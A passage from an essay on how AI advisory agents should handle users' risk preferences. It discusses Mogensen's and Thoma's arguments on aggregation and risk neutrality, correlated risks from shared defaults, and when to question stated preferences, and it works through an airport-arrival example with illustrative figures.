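Applying one risk attitude to a whole group can also conflict with respecting each person's own attitude. Mogensen imagines two equally cautious people and two arrangements, the first of which gives each person a lottery they prefer to the one they would get in the second. The arrangements differ only in who wins what, so the two people's total winnings are the same whichever ticket comes up. A decision-maker who looks only at the total, however cautiously, will be indifferent between the arrangements, although both people prefer the first. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism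 and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) makes the related objection that Buchak's way of evaluating uncertain outcomes for a society can go against what everyone in it prefers. For an AI system that advises users one at a time, this is a reason to apply any rule about risk to each user's own prospects rather than to the users' combined results.

The rule also doesn't specify what counts as knowing someone's attitude. One round of survey questions leaves an error of 0.67, so a developer would know the user's attitude only partly. The developer could treat the answer as the user's decision and follow it, or assume the most cautious attitude compatible with it. The second would give most users more cautious advice than they asked for.

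### Does a system that makes many choices have to be risk-neutral?

The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, argues that how an AI system should treat risk depends on whom it represents. If it represents one user, it should be able to share that user's caution. If it represents a company or regulator that controls many systems at once, it should be risk-neutral in each choice.

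In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma thinks that choice is neither irrational nor immoral. But suppose a designer has to decide 100 independent cases like this at once. Always taking the certain option saves 100 people. Always taking the gamble saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100.

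A self-driving car might have to choose between staying in its lane, with a 0.3 per cent chance of killing one person, and changing lanes, with a 0.1 per cent chance of killing two. Some drivers would stay in lane to rule out two deaths. Across 100,000 such situations, staying would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200, so a designer, whose choice applies to all of them, would find that caution very hard to defend.

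This argument concerns risk neutrality about value, such as lives saved. A system can be neutral in this sense and still be cautious about money. If a second 50,000 dollars is worth less to a user than the first, a system that maximises expected value to that user will turn down some gambles that would make money on average. The argument rules out only the extra caution that Buchak's theory allows.

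It also works best when the gains and losses fall on the same person, as with the traveller who buys 20 restricted fares, or when it doesn't matter who receives them. But if an assistant persuades a million people to take risky jobs, those who become unemployed don't receive the higher salaries of those who succeed. Thoma acknowledges that a cautious user would not endorse a risk-neutral choice just because it does better across many users.

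The outcomes must also be independent. A fall in share prices hits everyone who owns shares at once, so giving millions of users the same portfolio doesn't average the risk away. If they all held Schwab's moderate portfolio, they could all lose about a third of their savings in the same crash. A shared default may even increase the risk, because many agents following the same rule could sell at the same time. Clatterbuck and colleagues point to sudden crashes in markets dominated by high-speed automated trading.

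Thoma doesn't claim that one perspective is always right. Representing users individually, through risk settings they can change, respects reasonable disagreement about risk but can lead to results that are almost certainly worse overall. Taking the designer's perspective avoids those results but gives companies and governments control over decisions that individuals used to make. The reasons for following the individual seem stronger for a user's own savings or career than for a car that endangers strangers, where the total number of deaths is hard to set aside.

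### When should the system question the user's answer?

A stated risk preference may rest on a mistake, as when someone refuses an investment because they overestimate the chance of losing everything. The system can correct the mistake without overruling the person by describing the odds accurately and asking again. If they still refuse, the system has little basis for treating their caution as an error, because the experiments described earlier have not shown that ordinary caution comes mostly from miscalculating the odds.

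People may also be cautious in each decision without wanting the long-term result. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of someone who approves only safe investments, one at a time, and so retires with much less money than they could have had. An agent that learns from these approvals will become increasingly cautious. It would do better to show the user the likely range of their retirement savings under each approach and ask which they prefer.

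Caution about one outcome can also make another more dangerous. A self-driving car might speed because its passenger hates being late. The car may use that preference to decide how early to leave, but the preference can't justify putting other road users at risk.

Because users' answers are unstable, a system should be slow to make large changes. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that, after a bad result, an agent could tell the user how likely that result was and ask whether to keep making such decisions. This gives the user useful information, but someone who has just missed a flight may answer more cautiously than they would a month later. Asking after good results as well would reduce that bias.

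Questions also take time, and users who face too many will click through them or stop using the system. A long questionnaire would not be worth the time for a 20-dollar difference in fares. Even half an hour of questions would be worthwhile for the choice between two jobs, where a poor default cost some users the equivalent of 5,000 to 10,000 dollars a year.

### An airport trip under the three policies

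Suppose an agent has to decide how early a user should arrive for an international flight. Waiting costs the user $20 an hour, and missing the flight costs $600. The self-ratings in the table are the ones Clatterbuck and colleagues match with each arrival time, but the chances of missing the flight are invented. The last column shows the weight the user must give to a missed flight, as a multiple of its $600 cost, for each arrival time to be the best choice. A risk-neutral user has a weight of 1.

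| Arrival before departure | Self-rating (0–10) | Chance of missing the flight | Average cost in dollars | Best for a weight of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9–10 | 25% | 170 | less than 0.2 |
| 2 hours | 7–8 | 6% | 76 | 0.2 to 0.7 |
| 3 hours | 4–6 | 1.5% | 69 | 0.7 to 3.3 |
| 4 hours | 2–3 | 0.5% | 83 | 3.3 to 17 |
| 6 hours | 0–1 | 0.1% | 121 | more than 17 |

With one default, the agent tells everybody to arrive three hours early. This suits a risk-neutral user and one who gives a missed flight three times as much weight. If we assume that the average user gives it a weight of 2, and that the weight doubles with each standard deviation of extra caution, three hours is the best choice for about 69 per cent of users.

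With group defaults, the agent uses the four facts from the earlier table. For a 70-year-old woman in a typical Western European country who rates her mathematical ability as average, region, sex and age put her expected lasting preference about 0.8 standard deviations on the cautious side of the world average. The agent therefore tells her to arrive four hours early, which is right for only about 54 per cent of women like her. Across all users, the share who get their best arrival time rises from 69 to about 72 per cent.

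If the agent asks the survey questions instead, the share rises to about 76 per cent, provided the agent allows for noise in the answers. Suppose a user rates their willingness to take risks at 10. If the agent takes that answer literally, it will follow the table and have them arrive at the airport one hour before departure, at an average cost of 170 dollars. If it allows for noise, it will give them a weight of about 0.7 and should choose two hours, at an average cost of 76 dollars.

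These gains are small because three hours suits most people anyway. The agent could learn more by asking what happens if the user misses the flight. A user who would miss a wedding, and would pay 5,000 dollars to avoid that, should arrive four hours early if they are risk-neutral and six hours early if their weight is above 2.
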